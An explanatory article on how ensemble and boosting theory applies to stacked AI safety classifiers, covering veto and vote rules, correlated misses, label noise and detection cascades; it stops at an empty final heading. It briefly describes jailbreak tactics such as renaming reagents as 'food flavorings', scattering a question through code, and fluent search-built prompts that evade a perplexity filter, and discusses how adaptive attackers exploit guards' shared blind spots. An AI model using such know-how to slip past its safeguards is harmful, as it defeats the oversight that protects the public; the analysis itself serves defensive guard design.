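# Boosting, cascades and classifier diversity: what ensemble theory says about stacked AI guards

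## What is a stack of guards, and when does a second guard help?

A guard is a classifier that checks a large language model's input, output or internal activity and can block an exchange it classifies as harmful. Companies that offer models to the public use guards because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards). They most want to block exchanges that involve cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both run several guards around a single model. Guards that protect the same model form a stack, and each guard is a member of the stack.

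In machine learning terms, a stack of guards is an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose outputs are combined into one decision. Researchers have studied ensembles for decades and know a fair amount about when an ensemble beats its best member and how to train members that make different errors. Most of that work assumes that nobody chooses the inputs to fool the classifiers. People who want a harmful answer do choose their inputs to get past the guards, so how much of the theory applies to guards is an open question.

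### Kinds of guard

An input classifier reads the user's prompt. An output classifier reads the model's answer, usually as the model writes it, and can cut the answer off midway. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired the two. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and block. According to Anthropic, the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

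Classifiers that judge the prompt and the answer separately miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that did not have the prompt. Other attackers scattered a harmful question through a file of computer code, in fragments that were harmless individually, and asked the model to reassemble it. An exchange classifier catches some of these attacks by reading the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack both designs, and counted a jailbreak as serious if it drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The older pair of separate classifiers let through 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier let through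 2 in 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate was a little under half that of the pair, although a count of 2 makes the ratio rough, and it used about 50% more computing.

A linear probe uses a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Since the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*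 (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind now uses probes, some of them more elaborate than a weighted sum, against cyber misuse of its Gemini models.

### Misses, false refusals and thresholds

A guard can make two kinds of error. A miss (false negative) is a harmful exchange that the guard admits, and a false refusal (false positive) is a harmless exchange that it blocks. Most guards give each exchange a score and block it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals.

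Anthropic describes its choice of threshold as a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its guards block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin unusually wide for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Better training can improve the trade-off between blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology guard and retrained it. The system then diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a less capable model, and Anthropic says the guard still generally caught harmful requests.

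Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a small rate of false refusals annoys many people. Cunningham and colleagues say that a rate of 0.38% on real traffic limited the use of Anthropic's earlier system, and they report 0.05% for its successor. Developers therefore tend to set a limit on false refusals and accept the miss rate that results. They run the guard on harmless text and set its threshold so that it blocks only the permitted share. Cunningham and colleagues allowed theirs to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

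Such a budget holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a probe's threshold to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The probe then blocked 26% of a set of harmless prompts that benchmark designers wrote as counterparts to harmful ones.

### Three ways to combine members

Under a veto rule, the stack blocks an exchange if any member blocks it. Under a majority vote, more than half the members have to block it. Under the third rule, the stack takes a weighted average of the members' scores and applies a single threshold to the result.

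The choice matters. Suppose three guards each miss 10% of harmful exchanges and wrongly refuse 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Misses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 10% | 1% |
| Three guards, veto | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Three guards, majority vote | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The veto misses far less harm than the single guard but wrongly blocks ordinary users about three times as often. The majority vote improves on the single guard in both columns, because the other guards outvote one that errs alone. A weighted average has no row because its error rates depend on how the scores are distributed and where the developer sets the threshold.

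Anthropic's production system uses such an average. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the system an escalation cascade. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The scores are logits, numbers that run from strongly negative (harmless) to strongly positive (harmful). If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the average is −0.25, and with a threshold at zero the exchange goes through. If each member could veto an exchange at that same threshold, the probe's +2 would have blocked it.

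OpenAI's design partly resembles a veto. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several fast classifiers that check whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. A flag from any one of them sends the conversation to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that decides whether to block.

Most classical ensemble theory concerns votes and averages. Its central idea is that members with different errors correct one another, but when any single guard can veto a request, the others cannot correct its false refusals. Theorems about voting may still offer some guidance for a stack with a veto, but applying them requires a separate argument.

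### The arithmetic of two guards

Under a veto, a harmful exchange gets through only if every member misses it. Advocates of stacking usually multiply the members' miss rates to estimate how often this happens, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is correct only if the members fail independently.

For two guards that judge the same input there is an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed apply to language-model safeguards. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of the two guards. For each harmful input, write 1 if a guard misses it and 0 if the guard blocks it, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two resulting columns of ones and zeros. Then

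joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ).

This follows from the definition of correlation. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance equals ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. A column of ones and zeros with average p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)).

For two guards that each miss 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The last column of the table gives false refusals under a veto when each guard wrongly refuses 1% of harmless exchanges. For illustration, that column uses the same correlation for false refusals as for misses, though the two may differ in real guards.

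| Correlation ρ | Both guards miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches | False refusals under veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 1.99% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 1.69% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 1.40% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the stack's miss rate is more than six times the product of the guards' individual miss rates. Real pairs can fall at either end of this range. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. A judge paired with a set of hand-written rules had a joint miss rate close to the product of their individual rates.

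Positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second guard but doesn't eliminate it, as long as the second guard catches anything the first misses. Negative correlation lowers the stack's miss rate below what independent guards would achieve, and a small amount can bring it to zero. For two guards that each miss 10%, this happens at a ρ of about −0.11, where they have no misses in common.

When the miss rates differ, ρ is also harder to interpret. If one guard misses 10% and the other 30%, the correlation cannot rise above about 0.51, and at that value the weaker guard misses everything the better one misses. A second guard whose correlation with the first is 0.5 can therefore be moderately useful in one stack and nearly useless in another.

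Correlation has the opposite effect on false refusals. Guards that flag the same harmless requests refuse fewer in total than guards that flag different ones, so the second guard that improves security the most may also add the most false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless prompts. At least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60% of the prompts, compared with the 81% expected if the refusals were independent. However, the assembled stack refused 83%. Two of the safeguards altered the prompt or its context instead of only classifying it, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. The formula for two guards does not cover such interactions.

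To decide whether a second guard is worth having, a developer should compare one guard with two at the same total rate of false refusals, say 1%. A single guard can use the whole 1%. Two guards under a veto get about 0.5% each, so the developer has to raise both thresholds, and both guards will miss more. Suppose each guard's miss rate rises from 10% to 14% (an invented figure, but some increase is to be expected). The pair then jointly misses about 2% of harmful exchanges when ρ is 0, and 10%, the same as the single guard, when ρ is about 0.67. Above that value the developer would do better to keep one guard at the full 1%, though overlap between the false refusals would raise the break-even point somewhat.

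### Training a guard on what beat the others

A second guard is useful when it catches attacks that the first misses, so an obvious proposal is to train it to do that. The developer collects the stack's remaining errors, mainly attacks that got past every guard so far, trains a new guard on them, adds it to the stack and repeats.

Developers already do something close to this when they repair a guard. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around the guards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the response, a new classifier that targets the reported behaviour and blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, and the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. OpenAI likewise improved its guards' coverage of jailbreaks that automated attackers had found.

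Some researchers have automated the repair. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the deployed guard rates the difficulty of new training examples, and the next version trains mostly on examples the current one gets wrong. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard continuously against an attacker that evolves alongside it, and reports that the guard catches 95% of unsafe material on average across nine benchmarks. Both methods update a single guard, whereas the stacking proposal keeps the old guard running and adds the new one beside it.

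This looks very much like boosting in where each new member's training data come from. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, trains classifiers one after another, each time giving extra weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. But it combines its classifiers by a weighted vote rather than a veto, and it uses the same set of examples throughout.

For part of its stack, OpenAI instead separated the training that taught GPT-5.6 to refuse dangerous biology requests from the training of its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is meant to bring ρ close to zero, while training one guard on another's misses is meant to make ρ negative, like the −0.11 in the worked example. The second method also ties the new guard's design to a particular record of past attacks.

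That record goes out of date if the attackers change their methods. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who chooses inputs after seeing the defence or by probing it. Alotaibi and Ahmed simulated one with a search program that tried prompts, checked them against the safeguard and kept working from the ones that passed. One of their safeguards blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. With the same threshold for both attackers, it stopped all 100 prompts that carried a machine-made string of odd characters and none of the 100 that the search had built from fluent sentences.

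The quantities p₁, p₂ and ρ are averages over a population of harmful inputs, and an adaptive adversary chooses that population. If two guards both miss the same 1% of past attacks, an attacker who learns what those attacks have in common can send only attacks of that kind.

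## How does boosting train each classifier on earlier mistakes?

Boosting builds one accurate classifier out of many inaccurate ones. It grew out of work by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, who asked in the late 1980s whether a learning method that does only slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that is as accurate as you like. Robert Schapire proved in 1989 that it can, and Yoav Freund found a more efficient construction a year later. Freund's version required users to know in advance how much better than chance the classifiers would be, which they rarely do. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, removed that requirement.

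*A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) explains the idea with a gambler who wants a program that picks winning horses. An expert can't state a general rule, but when shown a particular set of races he can offer a rule of thumb, such as betting on the horse that has recently won the most races. The gambler then has to decide which races to show the expert next and how to combine the resulting rules. AdaBoost handles the first problem by weighting the examples and the second by giving each classifier a weighted vote.

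### The algorithm

The developer starts with m examples, each labelled +1 or −1 (for a guard, harmful or harmless). AdaBoost then runs as follows.

1. Give every example the same weight, 1/m.
2. Train a classifier on the weighted examples. If the learning method cannot use weights, draw a new training sample in which an example's chance of selection equals its weight.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that the classifier gets wrong. This total is its weighted error, e.
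4. Give the classifier a vote of a = ½ ln((1 − e)/e).
5. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by exp(a) and the weight of each correctly classified example by exp(−a). Then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

To classify a new input, AdaBoost multiplies each classifier's answer (+1 or −1) by its vote a, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. A classifier with a weighted error of 0.1 has a vote of 1.10. At an error of 0.3 the vote is 0.42, and at 0.5, the level of a coin flip, it is zero.

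### A worked example

If ten examples each have a weight of 0.10 and the first classifier gets three of them wrong, its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. Step 5 multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by about 1.53, raising each to 0.153, and the other weights by about 0.65, lowering each to 0.065. The weights now sum to 0.917, and dividing by that sum gives each of the three misclassified examples a weight of 0.167 and each of the other seven a weight of 0.071.

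The three misclassified examples together now hold exactly half the weight, so the classifier that got them wrong has an error of one half on the new weights. This happens for any value of e because, before the division, the misclassified examples have a total weight of e · exp(a) and the correct ones (1 − e) · exp(−a), and both equal √(e(1 − e)). Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, note that the update removes the last classifier's advantage exactly.

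Boosting forces each new classifier to differ from the last, because repeating the last one would do no better than chance on the reweighted examples. But the two can still be similar. A second classifier that missed only two of the same three examples would have a weighted error of 0.333, which is low enough for boosting to continue. Yet on the original ten examples, the correlation between the two classifiers' errors would be about 0.76, and as a second guard it would catch only one of the first guard's three misses. The reweighting also reduces only the most recent classifier to chance, so the third classifier can be very similar to the first.

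Suppose instead that the second classifier misses three examples that the first got right, and the third misses the remaining four. Their weighted errors are 0.214 and 0.182, and their votes are 0.65 and 0.75.

| Examples | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Weight in round 3 | Final vote for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three missed by the first classifier | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 | +0.98 |
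| Three missed by the second | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 | +0.53 |
| Four missed by the third | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | +0.32 |

The weighted vote gets all ten right, although no single classifier gets more than seven. If any one of the three classifiers could veto an example instead, they would catch every harmful example but also block every harmless one, because each example has one classifier that gets it wrong.

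### The bound on training error

Freund and Schapire proved that the final vote's training error, the share of training examples it gets wrong, is at most the product of 2√(e(1 − e)) over all rounds. If e is 0.3 in every round, each factor is 0.917 and the product after 30 rounds is about 0.073, so the final vote gets at most about 7.3% of the training examples wrong. If e were 0.45 in every round, reaching the same bound would take about 520 rounds.

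The proof starts from the factor 2√(e(1 − e)), which is the sum by which step 5 divides the weights (0.917 in the worked example). Without that division, an example's weight after the last round would be 1/m times exp(−v), where v is the final vote for its correct label. If the final vote gets the example wrong, v is zero or negative, so the weight is at least 1/m. The share of wrong examples therefore cannot exceed the total undivided weight, which is the product of the factors from all the rounds.

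The bound is loose when there are few classifiers. For the three in the table it is 0.58, while their training error is zero. For three classifiers with e at 0.3, the bound is 0.77, far above the first classifier's own error of 0.3, and it takes 14 rounds for the bound to fall below 0.3. A stack of guards has only a handful of members, so the theorem guarantees very little unless each member is highly accurate on its own weighted examples. That accuracy is harder to reach in later rounds, and Freund and Schapire expected errors to rise, because the weights shift towards the difficult cases.

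### The weak-learning assumption

The bound is useful only if e stays below ½ by some minimum amount in every round. The theory therefore assumes a weak learner, meaning a learning method that, for some fixed advantage γ (gamma) greater than zero, finds a classifier with a weighted error of at most ½ − γ for every weighting of the examples. AdaBoost then needs at most about ln(1/ε)/(2γ²) rounds to bring the training error down to ε, so halving γ quadruples the maximum number of rounds.

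"Every weighting" is a strong requirement, because it includes weightings that put nearly all the weight on the hardest examples. No method can meet it when, for example, two identical inputs have opposite labels. If each input gets half the weight, any classifier gets exactly one right and has an error of one half. Guards can face the same problem when a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker type the same question about a virus. A guard given only the question cannot tell them apart, however many rounds of training it gets, but one that is also given the rest of the conversation might.

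Boosting often works well with very simple classifiers. Freund and Schapire tested AdaBoost on 27 benchmark problems with "decision stumps", rules that look at a single feature of the input. The boosted stumps usually did about as well as C4.5, a standard program that builds full decision trees. In text classification, Schapire and Yoram Singer boosted rules that check only whether a word or phrase is present, and these boosted rules matched or beat four other methods in nearly all their tests. AdaBoost classifiers also form the stages of some detection cascades. But Freund and Schapire warn that boosting can do poorly when there is too little data, or when the individual classifiers are too complex or too weak.

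### Margins and new inputs

A low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on new inputs. In Freund and Schapire's first analysis, the error on new inputs is at most the training error plus a term that grows with √(Td/m), where T is the number of rounds, d measures how complex the individual classifiers are, and m is the number of training examples. This term suggests that boosting for too many rounds will overfit, meaning that the vote will fit accidents of the training data. This sometimes happens, but several early experimenters ran boosting for thousands of rounds without overfitting, and in some cases the error on new inputs kept falling long after the training error had reached zero.

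Schapire and three colleagues explained this with the margin. An example's margin is the votes for its correct label minus the votes against it, divided by the sum of all the votes a. It runs from −1, when every classifier is wrong, to +1, when every classifier is right. In the worked example the votes sum to 1.83, so the three groups have margins of 0.54, 0.29 and 0.18. All ten examples are already classified correctly, but further rounds could still raise the lowest margins, since boosting puts the most weight on the examples with the smallest margins.

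For any threshold θ (theta) above zero, their bound limits the error on new inputs, with high probability, to the share of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus a term that grows with √(d/(mθ²)). The bound does not depend on the number of boosting rounds. If boosting doubles the margin that nearly all training examples exceed, the second term halves, just as it would with four times as many training examples.

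The margin account does not explain everything, since algorithms that maximise the smallest margin directly did worse than AdaBoost in experiments. A large margin also means only that the classifiers agree about an input as it stands, but they may all change their answer when someone rewords it. Both bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, which is not true when an adversary adapts.

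### Boosting as a game

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) describes boosting as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The game is played on a table with a row for each available classifier and a column for each example. An entry is 1 if the classifier gets the example wrong and 0 otherwise. The learner chooses weights on the rows to make the weighted average of the entries low, while its opponent chooses weights on the columns to make it high.

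John von Neumann's minmax theorem states that, if both players may mix their choices, the outcome under best play is the same whoever commits first. Combined with the weak-learning assumption, this has a surprising consequence:

- Suppose the opponent commits first. Whatever weights it chooses, some classifier has an error of at most ½ − γ on them.
- By the theorem, the learner can do equally well if it commits first. So there is a single fixed mixture of classifiers with an average error of at most ½ − γ against every weighting.
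- One possible weighting puts everything on a single example. On each example, then, classifiers holding less than half the vote are wrong, and the weighted majority is right about all of them.

In the worked example, for instance, giving the three classifiers equal votes makes a third of the vote wrong on every example. The opponent can't push the error above a third, but it can stop the learner from doing better by placing a third of the weight on each group.

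Boosting finds such a mixture by playing the game repeatedly. In each round, the weight chooser lowers the weights of the examples that the last classifier got right, and the learner returns a classifier that does well under the new weights. Once the number of rounds reaches the order of ln(n)/γ², where n is the number of examples, a simple majority vote of the learner's classifiers is correct on every example. AdaBoost is a refinement that works even when γ is unknown.

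Like an attacker, the weight chooser always focuses on the examples where the current classifiers do badly. But it is part of the training procedure, and it can only move weight among examples that already have a column in the table. The 1996 proof allows a column for every possible input, but Freund and Schapire point out that in practice the booster computes all its weights over a labelled training set. The game in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* has the same limit, with one player selecting among the training examples and the other combining predictors.

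An attacker can write a prompt that wasn't among the training examples. If every classifier in the ensemble misclassifies it, any weighted vote among them will too, even if they classified every training example correctly. Researchers who use boosting to make classifiers robust to attack have to find some other way to supply new examples.

A developer could not include every column from the start, because nobody could label them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power 5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 11,500, so with γ at 0.2 the theory calls for some hundreds of thousands of rounds, or perhaps a few million, each adding a classifier.

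### What wrong labels do to boosting

AdaBoost cannot distinguish a hard example from a mislabelled one. If an example has the wrong label and every classifier gives the answer that is in fact right, AdaBoost counts each answer as a mistake. If the weighted error e is 0.3 in every round, the example's weight grows by a factor of 7/3 per round relative to that of a correctly labelled example that every classifier gets right, and after ten rounds it is nearly 4,800 times as large. Large weights can therefore help identify bad data. When Freund and Schapire looked at the most heavily weighted images in a handwritten character recognition task, many were mislabelled or ambiguous.

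Many wrong labels can severely reduce boosting's accuracy. In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (2000) compared AdaBoost with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the data (drawn with replacement) and gives them equal votes. On 33 datasets with their original labels, AdaBoost was significantly better than bagging on eight and significantly worse on one. Dietterich then randomly changed a share of the labels in nine of the datasets. The table counts the datasets on which AdaBoost was significantly better or worse than each alternative; the rest were ties.

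| Labels changed | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse | 5 better, 0 worse |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse | 1 better, 5 worse |
| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse | 1 better, 6 worse |
| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse | 0 better, 6 worse |

Dietterich acknowledges that his statistical test finds differences somewhat too often, but the reversal is too large and too consistent to be explained by that. He also tracked the weights on one dataset with 2,800 training examples, of which 560 (20%) had wrong labels. AdaBoost soon gave these mislabeled examples half of the total weight. The update rule would produce that share if the latest classifier's "mistakes" were mostly the wrong labels. The individual trees had error rates of around 45%. They also disagreed with each other a great deal, but this did not improve the ensemble.

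Boosting with a gentler rule than AdaBoost's exponential weights may still fail when some labels are wrong. Long and Servedio (2009) proved this for a large family of such rules in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. AdaBoost can be seen as minimising a total penalty, in which an example with final vote v for its label adds exp(−v). Other boosting methods use other penalties. The theorem covers every smooth, convex penalty that falls towards zero as v increases. Convexity means that the penalty for a mistake never levels off as the mistake gets worse. For any such penalty and any rate of random label flips between zero and one half, there is a dataset that the method learns perfectly from clean labels, but on which it gets half the examples wrong once the flips are added.

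Their dataset has four points, all labeled +1, and two base classifiers, which output a point's first and second coordinates. For some small positive number γ, the points are (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and two copies of (γ, −γ). The first coordinate is positive for all four, so a vote that uses only that coordinate classifies every point correctly. Suppose a small share of the labels is then flipped. The three points near zero get a large margin only if the first coordinate has a large weight, but that weight makes each flipped copy of (1, 0) wrong by a wide margin, which adds a lot to the loss. Shifting weight to the second coordinate lowers the total loss, because the gain on (γ, 5γ) outweighs the harm to the two copies of (γ, −γ). Both of those copies are then misclassified.

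This is a worst case, with data designed for each penalty and noise rate. Neither stopping early nor setting a fixed limit on the size of the votes solves the problem. Long and Servedio also built larger datasets on the same pattern, with 4,000 examples and 21 yes-or-no features, in which an equal vote of the features classifies every clean example correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost had an average training error of 33%, and the two gentler methods they tried had 30% and 27%.

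### Boosting methods that tolerate noise

Long and Servedio noted that the theorem does not apply to some boosting methods. Instead of taking one weighted vote, these methods arrange the classifiers in a branching program, a flowchart in which each answer determines which classifier to use next. They provably tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half, and at rates below a quarter they classify all four points of the counterexample correctly.

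Another option, used in Freund's BrownBoost, is a non-convex penalty that levels off, so that the method eventually stops focusing on an example it keeps getting wrong. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) proposes a similar method and reports that it is much more robust than AdaBoost on the problem Long and Servedio suggested. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) adds experimental support for BrownBoost.

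Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, dispute the usual reading of the theorem. They keep the convex penalties and the boosting procedure but replace the single linear weighted vote with other kinds of model, such as decision trees. On Long and Servedio's data, their algorithm learns the best possible classifier at any noise level below one half. They conclude that the failure comes from restricting the model to linear votes. Their analysis assumes that the training data cover every possible input, so it does not show how well the algorithm would do on new inputs. It also gives little reassurance about a stack that averages its members' scores, since that average is itself a linear vote.

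More recent work covers noise other than uniform random flips. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, minimise the worst-case probability of error and give guarantees for general kinds of label noise and limited training data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) considers an adversary who corrupts part of the training set, and draws on "smooth" boosting, which keeps any one example from gaining too much weight. If the weak learner tolerates corruption at a rate η, the boosted classifier can reach an error of ε while tolerating a rate proportional to η times ε. With η at 10% and a target error of 1%, the tolerated rate is on the order of 0.1%, so the guarantee covers only a small amount of corruption.

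### Disputed labels and guards

Labels for harm are often a matter of judgement. Two reviewers can disagree about the same question on a pathogen, and a developer can change its mind. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology guard, some requests presumably stopped counting as harmful, and any examples of them labelled under the old rules would then have the wrong label. Such errors also cluster on borderline requests. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes a noise model in which each input has its own chance of a wrong label, because experts find some inputs harder to label than others. Long and Servedio's theorem, by contrast, concerns noise that is equally likely to flip any label.

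Training a new guard on the current stack's apparent errors raises the share of wrong labels in its training data. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 labelled exchanges have the wrong label, and that the stack judges 97% of exchanges correctly, whether or not the label is right. The stack will disagree with the label on 294 correctly labelled exchanges, where it is wrong, and on 194 mislabelled ones, where it is right. If a developer trains the next guard on these 488 exchanges, 40% of its training labels will be wrong. If the stack's accuracy improves to 99%, that share rises to 67%. These figures are invented, but in general, the more accurate the existing guards are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that are really labelling mistakes.

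The problem should be smaller for attacks that testers have confirmed by obtaining a detailed harmful answer, and larger for borderline requests and reported false refusals. Developers can have people recheck examples whose labels several guards in a row contradict, much as AdaBoost's heaviest weights helped identify mislabelled characters.

Bad labels do more harm under the veto rule. AdaBoost gives a classifier with a weighted error of 0.45 a vote weight of only 0.10, so a classifier that learned mostly from wrong labels has little influence on the result. With a veto, a guard trained on the same labels can block any exchange by itself.

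## How does a detection cascade work, and which way round is a guard cascade?

A detection cascade passes an input through a series of classifiers, called stages. If any stage rejects the input, that decision is final, whereas in a boosted vote the other classifiers can outvote one that errs. An input counts as a detection only if every stage accepts it.

The best-known cascade is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001). Each stage learns from the mistakes of earlier stages, which makes the detector a closer model than AdaBoost for guards that can each decide alone. But a developer can arrange guards so that any one can block an exchange, or so that any one can clear it. These arrangements have opposite effects on misses and false refusals, and they leave different mistakes for the next guard to learn from.

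### The face detector

The program looks for faces by checking a square window at every position and size in an image. According to Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, a typical image has about 50,000 such windows, and at most a few dozen contain a face.

The classifiers classify a window by its rectangle features. A rectangle feature is the total brightness of the pixels in one rectangle minus the total in a neighbouring one (some versions use three or four rectangles). Viola and Jones's fuller account, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), counts about 160,000 possible features in a window of 24 by 24 pixels. To compute the features quickly, the program makes one pass over the image and stores, for every pixel, the sum of the pixels above it and to its left. The total for any rectangle then takes four look-ups, whatever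 its size.

AdaBoost selects the useful features. Each weak classifier compares a single feature with a threshold, so each round of boosting adds one feature to the vote. The first feature it selected measures whether the eyes are darker than the upper cheeks, and the second whether they are darker than the bridge of the nose.

A single boosted vote over 200 features found 95% of faces and wrongly flagged one non-face window in 14,084. At that rate, an image with 50,000 windows would produce three or four false faces, and Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million. More features would have helped, but each window would have taken longer to check, and 200 features already took 0.7 seconds per image.

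### Training each stage on what fooled the earlier ones

The cascade starts with a classifier that uses only two features. AdaBoost's usual threshold is meant to keep overall errors low, but later stages cannot recover a face rejected at this point. Viola and Jones therefore lowered the threshold until the classifier kept all the faces in a validation set. It still rejected half of the non-faces, using about 60 processor instructions per window.

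They built the rest of the cascade as follows.

1. Set goals for each stage, such as keeping at least 99% of faces and passing at most 30% of non-faces.
2. Train the stage with AdaBoost. Keep adding features, and lower the threshold after each addition so that the stage still keeps enough faces, until it meets both goals.
3. Run the cascade built so far over images that contain no faces, and collect the windows it wrongly accepts.
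4. Train the next stage on the original faces and these false detections. Repeat until the whole cascade makes few enough mistakes.

The images for step 3 contained about 350 million windows, and each stage used at most 6,000 of them as non-face examples. For the later stages, these were difficult cases. No one had to label them by hand, because any detection in an image without faces must be wrong.

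AdaBoost changes the weights on a fixed set of examples, whereas cascade training replaces the non-faces that the cascade already rejects with new ones. This addresses only false positives, where the cascade accepts a non-face. A face that an early stage rejects may stay in the training set, but no later stage can recover it when the detector runs.

The finished detector had 38 stages and 6,060 features. It rejected most windows after one or two stages, so it computed only eight features per window on average. It processed 15 images per second on a 700 MHz desktop computer. On a standard test set with 507 faces and 75 million windows, it found 91.4% of the faces with 50 false detections.

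Lowering the threshold after training is a crude way to avoid misses, because AdaBoost has already chosen the features for a different goal. Viola and Jones also say it is unclear whether AdaBoost's guarantees still hold after the change. In their work on asymmetric AdaBoost, they penalized a missed face more than a false detection during training. Giving faces extra weight only at the start did not work well, because the first classifier absorbed the whole effect and later rounds treated the two errors equally again, so they spread the extra weight over the rounds. For a 16-fold preference over four rounds, for example, the method doubles the relative weight of faces before each round. With this change, the full detector made about half as many false detections at a detection rate of 91%.

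A single classifier can also be trained on the mistakes of earlier stages. Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten 20-feature stages with a single 200-feature classifier trained on all the examples that the ten stages had used. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster. This suggests that a developer who has collected attacks that beat the current guards could do as well by retraining one guard on the whole collection as by adding new guards. It was a small experiment on faces, though, and nobody was trying to fool either detector.

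Viola and Jones also tried a majority vote of three complete detectors, trained with different initial non-faces and slightly different settings. At ten false detections, the vote found 81.1% of faces, compared with 76.1% for one detector. At 50 false detections the gain was under one percentage point, and at 167 the vote did slightly worse. They attribute the modest improvement to correlated errors.

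### Why the rates multiply

Suppose each of ten stages passes 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the non-faces. The whole cascade then passes about 90% of all faces (0.99¹⁰) and about 6 in a million non-faces (0.30¹⁰).

This looks like the error of multiplying guards' miss rates as if the guards failed independently. The difference is that Viola and Jones measure each stage's rate only on the examples that get through to it. For three stages, the calculation is

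P(pass all three) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given pass 1) × P(pass 3, given pass 1 and 2).

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it is exact however strongly the stages' errors are correlated.

For example, two stages might each pass 30% of randomly chosen non-faces, while the second passes 60% of the non-faces that the first has passed. Together they pass 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%, of non-faces, which is twice the 9% obtained by multiplying their standalone rates. The correlation between the two stages' errors is 0.43.

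Correlated errors still make the 30% target harder to reach. Non-faces that survive several stages look more like faces than most non-faces do, so a later stage that keeps the same share of faces passes a larger share of the non-faces it receives. Viola and Jones made up for this with larger classifiers. Their first stage has two features, while the average across all stages is about 160.

The product does rest on one assumption, that inputs after deployment have the same distribution as those used to measure the rates. Viola and Jones trained their detector on upright, frontal faces. It becomes unreliable when a head tilts more than about 15 degrees to the side, and it usually fails when something covers the eyes. In a crowd with covered eyes, the cascade would find far fewer than 90% of the faces, even though the arithmetic was right for the validation set.

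An adaptive adversary changes the distribution on purpose. A new kind of attack can alter both the first guard's pass rate and the mix of exchanges that reach the next, so none of the measured factors is guaranteed to hold. A developer could remeasure the rates on the new attacks, but only after finding them.

### Veto and escalation

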